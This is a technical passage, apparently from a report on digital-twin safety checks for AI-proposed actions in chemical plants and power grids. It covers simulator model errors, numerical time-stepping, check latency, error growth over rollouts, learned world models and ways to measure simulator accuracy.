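Even with a perfect starting state, errors in the equations can make a rollout inaccurate. Some of these errors are wrong parameter values, which engineers can correct by fitting the model to new measurements. The parameters of a biogas plant, for example, shift with the material operators feed into it, so the model needs regular recalibration. Missing physics is harder to correct, because no parameter value can reproduce an effect that the equations don't contain.

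The distillation column model in *OperAItor* omits flooding, in which rising vapour holds liquid up until the trays fill, and weeping, in which vapour flow is so weak that liquid drips through the holes in the trays. This did not affect the experiments, because the "real" plant was also simulated and lacked the same physics. But throughput cuts, which helped save the simulated plant, can cause weeping in a real column. A simulator without weeping would miss the resulting loss of separation, however well engineers had tuned it.

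Engineers also leave things out on purpose to gain speed. They have four main ways of doing so, which they can combine.

One way to make a simulator faster is to simplify the physics. Large-grid simulators commonly track the size and timing of the alternating voltage instead of tracing every wave. This works while the size and timing change slowly compared with the wave, but the electronics that connect solar panels and batteries can act faster than that. Even simplified models can be slow. In *A Study of Fixed versus Adaptive Step Sizes for Phasor Dynamics Simulations*, Roberts, Birchfield and colleagues (2026) simulated ten seconds of a synthetic grid with 70,000 buses, the junctions where lines and equipment meet. This took 155 or 347 seconds, depending on how they chose the time steps. A 200-bus grid took less than a quarter of a second.

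Another source of error is replacing curved relationships with straight lines that fit well only near one operating point. Suppose the reaction rate doubles with every 10 °C. A linear model fitted at 140 °C is less than 1% too low at 142 °C, but at 150 °C, the trip temperature, it gives 1.69 times the original rate instead of 2. It therefore understates the heat release by about 15% where accuracy matters most. *Predictive control of wastewater treatment plants as energy-autonomous water resource recovery facilities* (2025) handles a moving operating point by deriving a new linear model in each control cycle. The controller also uses that model to estimate the plant's state from the last eight hours of data. Refitting helps when the plant has drifted between cycles, but a large proposed action can still move the plant outside the range where the model fits well partway through a rollout.

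Reduced-order models keep the physics but describe it with fewer quantities. Engineers run a detailed simulator many times, find the patterns that account for most of the variation, and then calculate only the strength of each pattern. A thousand temperatures along a pipe might reduce to five patterns. The reduced model can only produce combinations of those five, so it may blur or miss a hot spot in an unusual place.

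The last way is to train a model, called a learned surrogate, on examples from a detailed simulator or from the plant. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Digital Twin for Dynamic Tray-Wise Modeling of Distillation Columns* (2026) overgeneralizes when it motivates this approach by arguing that physics-based twins are too slow for real-time use. With GPT-5 nano under the event-driven schedule, the physics-based twin in *OperAItor* needed about a minute and a half of computing per decision to run all its 30-minute rollouts. The physics-informed network paper also acknowledges that purely data-driven models offer no thermodynamic guarantees once they extrapolate. Outside its training data, a surrogate can break basic physical laws, for example by predicting more energy leaving a column than entered it.

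### Learned simulators outside their training data

Wang and colleagues distinguish physics simulators, which may come with stated assumptions about where they are valid, from learned simulators, which depend on their data and on how well they generalise. Checking whether a neural network was trained on enough situations like the present one is much harder than checking whether a column is within the range of a vapour-pressure formula.

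*A Simulation-Driven Digital Workflow Integrating Bayesian Optimization for Early-Stage Process Design* (2026) compared several families of surrogate on a methyl acetate process, using training data that covered about 52% of the design space. As expected, errors rose outside the training range. Families that did well inside the range also tended to do comparatively well outside it. This helps in choosing a surrogate, but the chosen one may still be too inaccurate to vet an action.

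*Physics-Informed Neural Networks as Fast Surrogate Models for Electrochemical Flow Reactors* (2026) tests extrapolation by raising one input at a time above its training maximum, in steps measured as a percentage of the training range. This method identifies the inputs a surrogate is most sensitive to, but it can miss errors caused by combinations of inputs. Plant faults often produce unusual combinations of ordinary values, such as a routine level setpoint in a leaking drum.

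Learned simulators for robots are often *world models*, in the sense of models that take recent camera frames and a proposed action and generate the frames that should follow. Their mistakes can be hard to spot because the images still look realistic. Hansen and Wang (*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, 2026) studied these mistakes in a model with 350 million parameters. They trained it on 200 simulated control tasks, such as moving objects and playing arcade games, and held back ten more.

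They found three kinds of failure. In the first, the model misreads the scene before predicting anything. Shown an unfamiliar maze, it may place the agent and the goal correctly but draw the walls of a maze from its training data. The network can make this starting-state error even when the camera image is perfect. In the second, the model largely ignores the action and generates a plausible future that would look much the same whatever the robot did. In the third, something physically impossible happens as the rollout goes on, such as a ball jumping back into play after a point in Pong.

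A simulator that ignores the action is an especially serious problem for a pre-execution check, because the check would give nearly the same result for every proposal. Hansen and Wang tested for this by swapping in actions from other examples and measuring how much the prediction error rose. On the ten unseen tasks, the wrong actions raised the original model's error by only 12%. After the model was trained further on 50 recorded runs of human play for each task, the wrong actions raised its error by 142%.

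For the unseen tasks, most of the error was already present in the model's encoding of the scene. Over whole rollouts, the original model's squared error was roughly 17 times that of repeating the last real frame. Retraining only the part that predicts motion barely helped. When Hansen and Wang also retrained the part that encodes and decodes images, the model beat the repeated frame, even with data from random actions.

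Hansen and Wang attribute all three failures to too little training data. The 20 tasks with the most data supplied 26% of all frames, while the 20 with the least supplied 0.7%. Sampling every task equally improved predictions across the training tasks but not rollouts on the unseen tasks, which needed new data.

Three signals from the model can also help predict its errors: how much the results disagree when the same prediction is run with several random seeds, how much a predicted frame changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again, and how much the prediction shifts while the network is still refining it. Across 9,000 test sequences, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the actual rollout error. A check could use such a signal to return no verdict when the model is likely to be wrong. But the sequences came from tasks in the training set, and a correlation of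 0.8 still leaves some badly wrong predictions with a low warning score. All the tasks were simulated, so the signals were not tested with real sensor noise in this work.

A poor world model can also look accurate when little in the scene moves. Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, compared the futures that two robot models predicted with what happened when the robot carried out the actions. Successful attempts usually matched their predictions better than failed ones. On some tasks, such as turning on a tap, failed attempts matched better because the robot got stuck and the model had correctly predicted that little would move. A plant simulator could likewise look accurate during weeks of steady operation without ever predicting a large change correctly.

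Surrogates can also lose accuracy after deployment. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review, finds that developers often validate a surrogate on held-out data and then deploy it without any way to tell whether it stays accurate. It also notes that a surrogate trained on simulations may need inputs that are delayed, estimated or missing in a running plant. Using the surrogate then adds work for the state estimator.

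### Errors from the time steps

Even with correct equations, a simulator needs a numerical method to solve them over time. The simplest, forward Euler, calculates how fast a quantity is changing at the start of each time step and assumes that rate holds until the end of the step.

Suppose the reactor is 10 °C above its normal temperature, and the excess decays with a 10-minute time constant. After 10 minutes, 0.368 of the excess should remain, or about 3.7 °C. Forward Euler multiplies the excess by (1 − h/10) at each step, where h is the step length in minutes:

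- Ten 1-minute steps leave 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349, or 3.5 °C.
- Two 5-minute steps leave 0.5² = 0.25, or 2.5 °C.

Both results are too low because the real decay slows during each step and the method doesn't account for that. With 5-minute steps, the simulated reactor is 1.2 °C cooler than the real one, an error in the unsafe direction.

Steps longer than 20 minutes fail completely because the multiplier is below −1, so the excess changes sign and grows at every step. With 25-minute steps, an excess of 10 °C becomes −15 °C and then 22.5 °C. *Stability conditions for the explicit integration* (2018) gives the general form of this limit on step length. The fastest process in the model sets the limit, even when nobody is interested in that process. If the simulator includes a valve with a 3-second time constant, forward Euler needs steps shorter than 6 seconds.

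Backward Euler avoids this limit by using the rate of change at the end of the step. That rate depends on the value being computed, so the method has to solve an equation at every step. *Revisiting Power Systems Time-domain Simulation Methods and Models* (2023) explains that, for power grids, such methods need more computing per step but can handle models that mix very fast and very slow processes. For the decaying temperature, backward Euler divides the excess by (1 + h/10) at each step, so the excess shrinks whatever the step length.

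The same stability can hide a real danger. Backward Euler shrinks oscillations that should continue at full strength, as *Sim-to-Real for Soft Robots using Differentiable FEM* (2022) shows with a short derivation. Each step multiplies the size of an undamped oscillation by

1 / √(1 + (ωh)²)

where ω is the frequency in radians per second and h is the step in seconds. Take a power swing of 0.25 Hz, one cycle every four seconds, which neither grows nor shrinks. With 0.1-second steps, the multiplier is about 0.988. After 100 steps, or 10 seconds, the simulated swing has shrunk to about 30% of its original size, and an undamped system looks stable. The method can even reverse the verdict on a growing swing. If the real swing would grow 2.7-fold in those 10 seconds, backward Euler shows it shrinking to about 79%.

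Huang and Tzounas (2025), in *Matrix Pencil-Based Analysis of Multirate Simulation Schemes*, found this false damping in a standard test grid with nine buses and three generators, using different step lengths for the fast and slow parts of the grid. The grid's main oscillation, at about 1.3 Hz, has little damping, and using backward Euler throughout led to "significant numerical overdamping". By the formula for damped oscillations, even plain backward Euler with 5-millisecond steps would make the simulated damping nearly twice the real value.

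The trapezoidal method, which averages the rates at the start and end of a step, keeps an undamped oscillation at its full size. In the nine-bus grid, it made the oscillation look slightly less damped than it was. For a safety check, this is better than making the oscillation look more damped. The most accurate combination used backward Euler for a preliminary prediction and the trapezoidal method for the solution. When forward Euler was used for the prediction instead, the simulation became unstable as the steps grew longer. Shorter steps for the fast part did not always reduce the error, because the simulator then relied on more interpolated values from the slow part.

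A step length that works in calm conditions may be too long during a fault, when a check matters most. Roberts and colleagues measured the error of each step on four grids of up to 2,000 buses, using a fixed step of 1/240 of a second, a quarter of an AC cycle. Before a simulated fault the errors were tiny. The fault raised them by several orders of magnitude, and the worst steps had errors of around 1%.

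An adaptive method estimates its error as it runs, shortens the step when the estimate is too large and lengthens it again when the grid settles. For the same overall accuracy, it ran 1.8 to 2.6 times as fast as a fixed-step method. But the user's tolerance applies to each step and does not limit the error of the whole run. On the largest grid, the overall error was 3.5% with a relative tolerance of about 0.005%.

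Repeating a run with shorter steps can expose numerical error. For the 0.25 Hz swing, cutting the step from 0.1 to 0.025 seconds leaves about 73% of the swing after 10 seconds instead of 30%. Vyas and Mercangöz ran this test on their plant model, which uses backward Euler with 6-second steps. Quartering the step changed the tested temperatures by only about 0.001 K. This suggests that numerical error was small in the conditions they tried, but the test could not reveal false damping because it included no oscillation. Their main experiments could not reveal it either, because the plant and its twin used the same numerical method and so shared its errors.

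### What happens while the check runs

If a simulation takes two minutes, even a perfect simulator tests the action on the plant as it was two minutes ago. In *OperAItor*, decisions by GPT-5 nano under the event-driven schedule took 118 seconds on average when checked on the twin, compared with 8 seconds without validation. Simulation took up about 117 of the 147 minutes of total decision time over the 20 scenarios. This delay did not affect the results because the plant's clock was paused. The software can also let the plant keep running, but Vyas and Mercangöz did not use that mode for the comparison.

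The fault timings give an idea of what a moving plant would add. When the pump that returns liquid to the column fails, the untended plant trips 6.9 minutes later. In a separate test, the monitoring software took 2.0 minutes to confirm this fault. Adding the average decision time gives a rough estimate of when the command would reach the plant:

| Model and check | Average decision time | Command after pump failure | Compared with the trip |
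|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, no validation | 8 s | 2.1 min | 4.8 min before |
| GPT-5 nano, digital twin | 118 s | 4.0 min | 2.9 min before |
| Qwen3 8B, digital twin | 336 s | 7.6 min | 0.7 min after |
| Mistral 7B, digital twin | 405 s | 8.8 min | 1.9 min after |

With Qwen3 or Mistral, the order to start the standby pump would typically arrive too late. Slow hardware causes much of this delay, since a single call to a locally run model could take up to 115 seconds. The averages cover all decisions, so an easy one might finish sooner. Still, pausing the clock removed a delay that could decide the outcome when a fault develops quickly.

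Even if a command arrives before the plant trips, the plant's state may have changed since the rollout began. The leaking drum loses 100 kmol an hour, or 3.3 kmol during a 118-second decision. The lowest level setpoint the AI may request is 16 kmol, only 5.4 kmol above the trip level of 10.6 kmol. For a drum near that setpoint, a rollout from the old state could start with up to 3.3 kmol too much liquid. The error would be smaller if the level controller had already reduced the outflow.

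Robot researchers face the same problem on a scale of fractions of a second, and they have a partial remedy. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VLASH*, start from the fact that a robot keeps moving while its AI model works out the next actions. The controller already knows which actions the robot will carry out in the meantime, so it can add them to the present position. If the robot is at s₁ and has actions a₁ and a₂ still to perform, the new plan should start from

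s₃ = s₁ + a₁ + a₂

In simulation, this raised accuracy by up to 30.5% compared with planning from the old position.

A plant check can do the same with its simulator:

1. Choose a fixed decision time that the check will rarely exceed, such as 3 minutes.
2. Simulate the plant 3 minutes ahead with its present setpoints and any commands already sent.
3. Start the no-action run and every proposal's run from that predicted state.
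4. Send the approved command at the 3-minute mark. If the check has not finished by then, discard the result and start again from new measurements.

The last step matters because a wrong estimate of the delay brings the original problem back. *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026) counts the whole delay, from capturing the camera image to sending the command. When the true delay is longer than the estimate, the robot switches to a command meant for a different position and makes a jump that smoothing cannot repair.

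Predicting forward is easier for a robot arm than for a chemical plant. The arm will be roughly where its commands put it, so simple addition can predict its position. A plant's state after 3 minutes has to come from the simulator, errors included, so a 30-minute rollout from that state depends on 33 minutes of prediction. Unexpected events can make both predictions wrong. Tang and colleagues note that the robot's future surroundings remain unknown, and *F2F-AP* (2026) tries to address this by predicting what the robot will observe. In a plant, a second pump could fail during the 3 minutes, and no prediction from the earlier state would include it.

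A faster simulator shortens the delay, but often by leaving out more of the plant. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how soon the fault would cause a trip. After the pump failure, a trip is less than 7 minutes away, so a rough answer in 5 seconds may be more useful than an accurate one in 2 minutes. The faulty pressure sensor does not lead to a trip for more than three hours, which leaves time to run the most detailed model available.

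## How errors grow over the simulated horizon

A simulator that is wrong by 0.1 °C after one minute may be wrong by 1 °C or 16 °C after half an hour, depending on the system it simulates. Every step after the first starts from a state that already contains the simulator's earlier errors, as *SkyJEPA* (2026) explains for a learned simulator of small quadcopters.

### The error bound

Let F be what the plant does in one step and G what the simulator does, both under the same action. If x_k is the real state after k steps and x̂_k is the predicted one, the error is e_k = |x̂_k − x_k|. (For a state with several quantities, the bars stand for a distance that combines them.) One step later the error is

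e_{k+1} = |G(x̂_k) − F(x_k)|

Adding and subtracting G(x_k), the simulator's prediction from the real state, splits this into two parts:

e_{k+1} ≤ |G(x̂_k) − G(x_k)| + |G(x_k) − F(x_k)|

The first part compares two simulator runs that start from different states. If L is the most by which one step can multiply the gap between two states, this part is at most L·e_k. The second part compares the simulator with the plant from the same start, so it is the one-step error. If ε is the largest one-step error, then

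e_{k+1} ≤ L·e_k + ε

Let e₀ be the error in the starting state. Applying the rule h times, once for each step of the horizon, gives

e_h ≤ L^h·e₀ + ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(h−1))

which simplifies to

e_h ≤ L^h·e₀ + ε(L^h − 1)/(L − 1), or e_h ≤ e₀ + hε when L = 1.

L can describe either the simulator or the plant. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) uses the simulator's L, as above. In *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, Song, Wang and Li (2026) use the plant's L, by adding and subtracting F(x̂_k) instead. Their ε has to cover the simulator's errors at the states the rollout visits, some of which the plant may never reach. The simulator's L is usually easier to work with, because engineers can estimate it by running the simulator from two slightly different starting states and can estimate ε from plant records, if the records include actions like the proposed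 one.

### Self-correcting, integrating and runaway systems

Suppose the simulator starts from the correct state and adds at most 0.1 °C of error in each one-minute step. The table shows the largest possible error for three values of L.

| L per minute | Kind of system | After 10 min | After 30 min | After 60 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Self-correcting | 0.65 °C | 0.96 °C | 1.0 °C |
| 1 | Integrating | 1.0 °C | 3.0 °C | 6.0 °C |
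| 1.1 | Runaway | 1.6 °C | 16.4 °C | 303 °C |

In a reactor whose excess temperature decays with a 10-minute time constant, about 90% of any difference between the simulated and real temperatures remains after each minute. Earlier errors therefore shrink as the simulator adds new ones. If the simulator adds an error of at most ε each minute and L is the fraction of existing error that remains, the total error never exceeds ε/(1 − L), here 1 °C, however long the rollout.

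A tank level is the usual example of an integrating system, because the tank keeps whatever extra liquid enters it. Suppose a rollout of the leaking reflux drum in *OperAItor* assumes a leak of 90 kmol an hour when the true rate is 100. If no controller corrects the level, the simulated drum holds 5 kmol too much after 30 minutes. This 10% error in the leak rate thus produces an error nearly as large as the 5.4 kmol between the lowest permitted level setpoint and the trip level.

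In a runaway system, differences amplify themselves. If a reaction's rate doubles with every 10 °C, one extra degree raises the heat release by about 7%. When the cooling cannot remove that extra heat, the reactor warms further and releases still more. At L = 1.1, an error doubles about every seven minutes. The bound becomes useless well before the hour is up, so the 303 °C in the table is not a realistic temperature error.

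The same reactor can change from one kind of behaviour to another, for example as its cooling coil gets dirty. L can also change during a rollout, so a tighter calculation would multiply the factors for each step instead of using the largest one throughout.

The starting error follows the same pattern. An error of 0.5 °C shrinks to 0.02 °C after 30 minutes at L = 0.9, stays at 0.5 °C at L = 1 and grows to 8.7 °C at L = 1.1. A better state estimate therefore helps most in a runaway system.

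Making the simulator more accurate extends the horizon less for a runaway system than for the tank. Halving ε halves the bound in all three cases. This doubles the time the tank's error takes to reach 3.0 units, from 30 minutes to 60, but delays the runaway reactor's error from reaching 16.4 °C by only 7 minutes, from 30 to 37. Engineers can shorten the rollout instead, but Wang and colleagues point out that a reliable short rollout does not show that the system stays safe afterwards.

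Values of L are comparable only for the same step length. A factor of 1.1 per minute is about 1.0016 per second, so a simulator with one-second steps could have an L very close to 1 and still describe a runaway.

### Why typical errors are smaller than the bound

The bound assumes that every step adds the largest possible error in the same direction, and that the dynamics always amplify the error as much as possible. These conditions seldom all hold in practice.

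*Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how large the gap can be. The example has two quantities that each keep 90% of their value at every step, and the first also gains the current value of the second. An error of 1 in the second quantity causes an error in the first that peaks at about 3.9 after nine or ten steps, falls to 1.4 after 30 and eventually dies out. But a single step can multiply some errors by 1.53. With L set to 1.53, the bound allows the starting error to grow more than 300,000-fold in 30 steps.

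The direction of the one-step errors matters too. A dirty cooling coil pushes the prediction the same way in every step, while random disturbances push it up in one step and down in another, so they partly cancel. For a steady bias b, the error after h steps from a correct start is

b(1 + L + L² + … + L^(h−1))

For independent random errors with standard deviation σ, the squares add instead, and the typical error is

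σ√(1 + L² + L⁴ + … + L^(2(h−1)))

With b and σ both at 0.1 °C, 30 one-minute steps give:

| L per minute | Steady bias | Random error (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.96 °C | 0.23 °C |
| 1 | 3.0 °C | 0.55 °C |
| 1.1 | 16.4 °C | 3.8 °C |

At L = 1, doubling the horizon doubles the effect of a bias but raises the effect of random error by only about 41%. After 30 minutes, a simulator with an average one-step error of 0.1 °C might be off by half a degree if the errors are random, or by three degrees if they are all in the same direction. Engineers therefore need to know how much of the error is bias. In a runaway system, even purely random errors become serious, because the dynamics amplify the earliest ones for the rest of the rollout.

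### Controllers inside the rollout

Including a plant's regulatory loops in a rollout can reduce error growth, because the loops respond to errors. Suppose a reactor's excess temperature would grow by 10% a minute without control, and the cooling controller removes 30% of the excess each minute. The combined factor is 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.8 per minute. With the same one-step error of 0.1 °C, the error bound after 30 minutes falls from 16.4 °C to 0.5 °C.

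This works only if the simulated controller responds to the predicted temperature as the real controller responds to the real temperature. The proposal must also leave the controller active, as a new temperature setpoint does. If the AI instead proposes a fixed valve opening, nothing corrects the temperature in the plant or in the rollout, and the factor goes back to 1.1.

Feedback can also move an error to where it is harder to notice. With a dirty coil, the real controller holds the temperature at its setpoint by opening the cooling valve further. The rollout may then predict the temperature correctly but show the valve at 60% when it is really at 85%. The plant then has much less cooling in reserve than the simulator shows, so a check should compare valve positions as well as temperatures.

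### Trips, saturation and contact

When the cooling valve in this example is fully open, a condition called saturation, the controller cannot increase the cooling any further, and L jumps from 0.8 to 1.1. If the simulator underestimates how far the valve has opened, the rollout reaches saturation too late or misses it, and so simulates a runaway reactor as a self-correcting one.

Trips and interlocks can make the simulator and the plant diverge more abruptly. In *OperAItor*, emergency cooling starts at 348 K. If the simulated reactor reaches only 347.9 K while the real one reaches 348.1 K, cooling starts in the plant but not in the simulation. No moderate value of L describes how the 0.2 K error grows in that step. The bound still holds until the plant and the simulator could first switch differently. After that, simulating both outcomes would be better than widening a single error band.

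Physical contact causes the same problem for robots. A gripper that is a few millimetres off may knock over a cup instead of grasping it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists contact-heavy tasks among those where long rollouts without new measurements are most fragile, and concludes that several remedies help but none removes the problem.

### The 2022 experiments on compounding error

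In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) tested which features of a system make a learned simulator's errors grow. They trained neural networks to predict one step ahead, ran them forward under recorded actions and measured the squared error at each step.

The most controlled tests used artificial linear systems with three state variables. The researchers could set each system's pole, the long-run factor by which a disturbance shrinks or grows per step. They also simulated a robot arm, a quadrotor and a cart balancing an upright rod, and used recordings from a real 27-gram quadrotor and a real four-legged robot.

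The system's dynamics had the strongest effect on the error. When the pole was well below 1, the error soon levelled off. As the pole approached 1, accuracy fell quickly, and above 1 the error grew too fast to plot. More random noise raised the error but didn't make it grow faster. Increasing the state from 3 to 81 quantities made little difference to the growth rate as long as the researchers limited how strongly the dynamics could stretch an error. The choice of neural network mattered less than the dynamics, and the best network varied by system.

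Lambert and colleagues note that in most cases the predictions were already useless for control by the time the error stopped growing. On the linear systems, a model that predicted zero at every step did about as well as the neural networks. An error curve can flatten because the predictions no longer contain any information about the present state and the error has reached the size of the system's normal variation.

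In the linear tests, the researchers also drew the system's response to actions at random for each trajectory, so the network could not learn it. When they removed the effect of actions, the error fell by a factor of about 100. Much of the error was therefore in predicting what actions do, which a pre-execution check has to predict. A plant's response to its valves is far more consistent, so the size of these errors does not apply to plants, although the pattern of growth agrees with the bound.

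The robot arm's joint angles also have a discontinuity, jumping from 360° to 0° at the end of a full turn. Describing each angle by its sine and cosine, which change smoothly, substantially improved the predictions, even though it raised the number of state quantities from 10 to 15.

### Training a simulator over several steps

Ordinary one-step training uses only correct starting states, while a rollout soon has to start from imperfect ones. Multi-step training reduces this mismatch. It keeps the one-step model but runs it for several steps during training and penalises the error after each:

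loss = α₁·(error after 1 step)² + … + α_h·(error after h steps)²

The weights α set how much each step counts in the loss. Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues (2024) found in *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics* that the multi-step loss helps mainly when the measurements are noisy.

To see why, suppose a quantity keeps a fraction θ of its value at each step. Dividing the next reading by the present value gives an estimate of θ, with an error equal to the sensor noise divided by the present value. Dividing the reading after two steps by the present value gives an estimate of θ², and taking the square root divides the error by about 2θ when the noise is small. With θ = 0.9, the typical error is about 56% of that of the one-step estimate. But strong noise biases the two-step estimate. Giving the two steps equal weight reduced the scatter in the researchers' simulations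 without adding a noticeable bias.

They then trained neural networks with up to 10 prediction steps in the loss. The eight datasets came from three simulated control tasks, with sensor noise of up to 5% of each quantity's range. On most datasets with noise, multi-step training clearly improved prediction accuracy averaged over the next 50 steps.

The method has drawbacks. Someone has to tune the weights, and equal weights, though common, were not the best. The new loss also has extra flat points where training can get stuck. Better predictions did not reliably lead to better control. On a noise-free task of swinging up a pole on a cart, training over 2 or 4 steps helped slightly and training over 10 steps did not help. With 1% noise, the models chosen for predictive accuracy did not improve control.

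*Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) compares three training methods for robot world models over 100 steps of recorded actions. The predicted images were similar at first, but one model drifted badly from step 50 in several runs. By step 100, its images were severely corrupted in all three runs from the longest tasks. A model trained only on recursive prediction did better, and the paper's own method did better still. This visual comparison of a few runs shows that the training method can delay the breakdown, but it is too limited to establish the typical delay.

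### Learned simulators that contract

The bound suggests another remedy, which is to make the simulator itself shrink errors. Bhand and Joshi (2026), in *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry*, tested whether multi-step training has this effect on the simulator. They drew random pairs of model states from held-out data, ran each pair forward for 20 steps and took the 95th percentile of how much the gap between the two states grew.

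On videos of drifting handwritten digits, multi-step training cut this 20-step growth from 4.96 to 1.01 and roughly halved the prediction error. L fell from about 1.08 per step to almost exactly 1. On two simulated control tasks, where the model also had to account for actions, the gap kept growing. For a pendulum, 20-step growth fell only from 2.51 to 1.74. Planning with the pendulum model did not improve, and its average score was slightly worse.

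A low L does not guarantee a small error if the real system does not contract. Suppose a real reactor's excess temperature grows by 10% a minute, but the simulator makes it shrink by 10%. From an excess of 1 °C, the real reactor is about 17 °C too hot after 30 minutes, while the simulated one is almost back to normal. The simulator's L is 0.9 and the bound still holds, but it needs a large ε to cover the whole run, because the one-step error grows from 0.2 °C at the start to 2 °C once the real excess reaches 10 °C. Testing the simulator only near normal operation would not reveal these larger errors.

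Learned simulators sometimes contract when they should not, so different states become harder to tell apart. Yalovetzky and Balestriero (2026), in *LeHami*, trained models on images of five simple mechanical systems, including a frictionless pendulum and a mass on a spring. Rollouts from two standard kinds of neural network contracted on all five. In a safety check, this could make a dangerous state drift towards a safe one. The effect resembles the false damping of backward Euler, but it comes from the learned model instead of the time steps.

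LeHami prevents this by preserving volume in the model's state space, so distinct states cannot merge. The same constraint rules out any steady state that nearby states settle into. The constraint suits a frictionless pendulum, but it would be wrong for a reactor that returns to its normal temperature.

Forcing a simulator to contract more does not reliably make it more accurate. *World Models with Predictable Long-Horizon Marginals* (2026) tests models with a built-in cap on how much of an initial error can carry over from one step to the next. A cap of 0.999 guarantees that the error shrinks 100-fold within 4,603 steps, and lower caps guarantee this sooner, but the models with lower caps were not consistently more accurate. The simulator should contract where the plant does, and by about as much.

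### Predicting several steps at once

A direct multi-step model predicts the whole period in one calculation from the present state and any planned actions, so it doesn't feed its predictions back in as inputs.

*A Multi-Plant Machine Learning Framework for Emission Prediction, Forecasting, and Control* (Fayaz, Montiel-Bohorquez and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of forecasting an hour of emissions, using two years of minute-by-minute records from a North American cement plant. One model predicted emissions a minute ahead and repeated this 60 times. The other predicted all 60 minutes at once. In the examples shown, the repeated forecasts diverged from the measured emissions within the first few minutes, and some had the wrong trend from the first step.

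The direct model did better, but not for the full hour. Averaged over 3,000 test periods, its error for nitrogen oxides levelled off at about 7% after 9 minutes. For carbon monoxide it reached about 7% after 6 minutes, while for carbon dioxide it stayed below 2% for up to 15 minutes. Beyond those times, the forecasts either drifted away from the measurements or fell back towards average behaviour. As in the 2022 experiments, useful prediction ends where the error curve flattens. These models forecast emissions from recent plant data, so the results do not show how well either approach predicts the effect of a new action.

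Somalwar and colleagues worked out when each approach should be most accurate, for linear systems and large amounts of data. If the model receives the complete state and has the right form, repeating a one-step model is the most accurate. A direct model has to learn separate parameters for every step ahead, so it needs more data. A one-step model trained over several steps falls in between in accuracy. If the model receives only part of the state, the order reverses.

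In the paper's two-quantity example, the best one-step prediction from a noisy reading of the first quantity alone keeps 99% of that reading, although the true system's long-run factor is 0.9 per step. Repeating that prediction 30 times keeps 74% of the original reading, far more than the roughly 4% given by 0.9 to the 30th power. The direct model can instead fit the 30-step relationship separately.

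The difference can affect control as well as prediction. In one test with an incomplete state, only the controller designed from the direct model kept the system stable. But the models in this study used only the latest reading. A plant's state estimator can recover some of the missing quantities from earlier readings, which would reduce the direct model's advantage. With a complete and correct simulator, such as the twin in *OperAItor*, there would be little reason to replace the step-by-step rollout.

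Song and colleagues tested a compromise called chunked prediction, in which one calculation covers a short block of steps. On simulated humanoid robots, the chunked model's errors still grew, but they were smaller than those of a repeated one-step model and grew more slowly. The robots performed best with blocks of 2 or 4 steps, and performance fell at 5.

Another drawback of chunked prediction for safety checks is that the model needs the actions for the whole block in advance, so a simulated controller or interlock cannot respond to events partway through. If the block covers ten minutes and an interlock would act after three, the model must have learned the interlock's effect from past data. Plants try to avoid setting off their interlocks, so those data may contain few examples.

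## How to measure accuracy for this use

To use error-growth formulas, engineers need figures for their particular plant, which they can get only by comparing the simulator with that plant. The most direct test is to start the simulator from a state in a recorded run, feed in the actions that followed, and compare its prediction with what the plant did. For a safety check, engineers also need to know how often the simulator's errors would have led to a wrong verdict on whether an action was safe.

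### Replaying recorded runs

Fitting adjusts a simulator until it matches certain runs, so a close match on those runs is weak evidence of how well it will match a new run. The test needs whole runs that were not used in the fitting. Holding back every tenth minute of a run is not enough, because the plant's state at 10:01 is almost the same as at 10:00.

Each run can supply many starting points. Some should come just before an intervention, such as a feed change or a pump start, and some during faults, because the check will have to work in those conditions. In its simulation handbook, NASA (2026) similarly advises using data from abnormal as well as normal conditions for AI models, and validating them on data independent of the training data.

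The replay should give the simulator only the information that would have been available at the time of the check. The starting state should be the estimate from that moment, without corrections from later readings. If a disturbance occurred during the recorded run, such as the cooling water warming up after ten minutes, feeding it into the simulator isolates the simulator's own error, but the safety margin has to cover the error the check would have made without that information.

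For N starting points, let x_i(h) be the real value h minutes after the i-th start and x̂_i(h) the predicted one. The root-mean-square error at that horizon is

RMSE(h) = √( (1/N) · Σ (x̂_i(h) − x_i(h))² )

Calculating this for every h gives a curve that shows how far ahead the simulator is accurate enough to use. The signed average of x̂_i(h) − x_i(h) shows how much of the error is bias. In their 2022 experiments, Lambert and colleagues rescaled every state quantity to a common range before adding up the errors, and plotted the median and 95th percentile at each step. For a plant check, separate curves for temperature, pressure and level are better, since each has its own limit. The 95th percentile matters more than the median here because the rare large errors cause the trips.

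Neither curve shows whether an error was large enough to matter. For a predicted peak x̂ below an upper limit, a more useful figure is

q = (x − x̂) / (limit − x̂)

where x is the real peak. This divides the error by the distance that the prediction left to the limit. With the trip at 150 °C and a predicted peak of 142 °C, a real peak of 146 °C gives q = 0.5, and a real peak of 151 °C gives q = 1.13. The real peak reaches the limit exactly when q reaches 1. The figure has no units, so engineers can compare a temperature error with a pressure error directly. It also ignores harmless differences in timing. A peak that arrives three minutes late can produce large minute-by-minute errors and still lead to the right verdict.

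### Why a lower average error can mean worse decisions

Suppose engineers test two simulators on eight recorded feed increases. The table gives the peak temperatures in °C. The plant tripped in the last two cases, where the recorded peak slightly overshot the 150 °C limit.

| Real peak | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| 136 | 136 | 142 |
| 138 | 138 | 132 |
| 140 | 140 | 146 |
| 142 | 142 | 136 |
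| 148 | 145 | 148.5 |
| 149 | 146 | 149.5 |
| 151 | 148 | 150.5 |
| 152 | 149 | 151.5 |

Simulator B is better for this check, even though its RMSE is 4.3 °C and simulator A's is 2.1 °C. A check that accepts every predicted peak below the 150 °C trip limit would get two of the eight decisions wrong with A and none with B. A is exact in ordinary operation but 3 °C too low near the limit, as a linear model fitted around 140 °C might be. B is off by 6 °C when the plant's peak is at least 8 °C below the limit, but by only half a degree near it.

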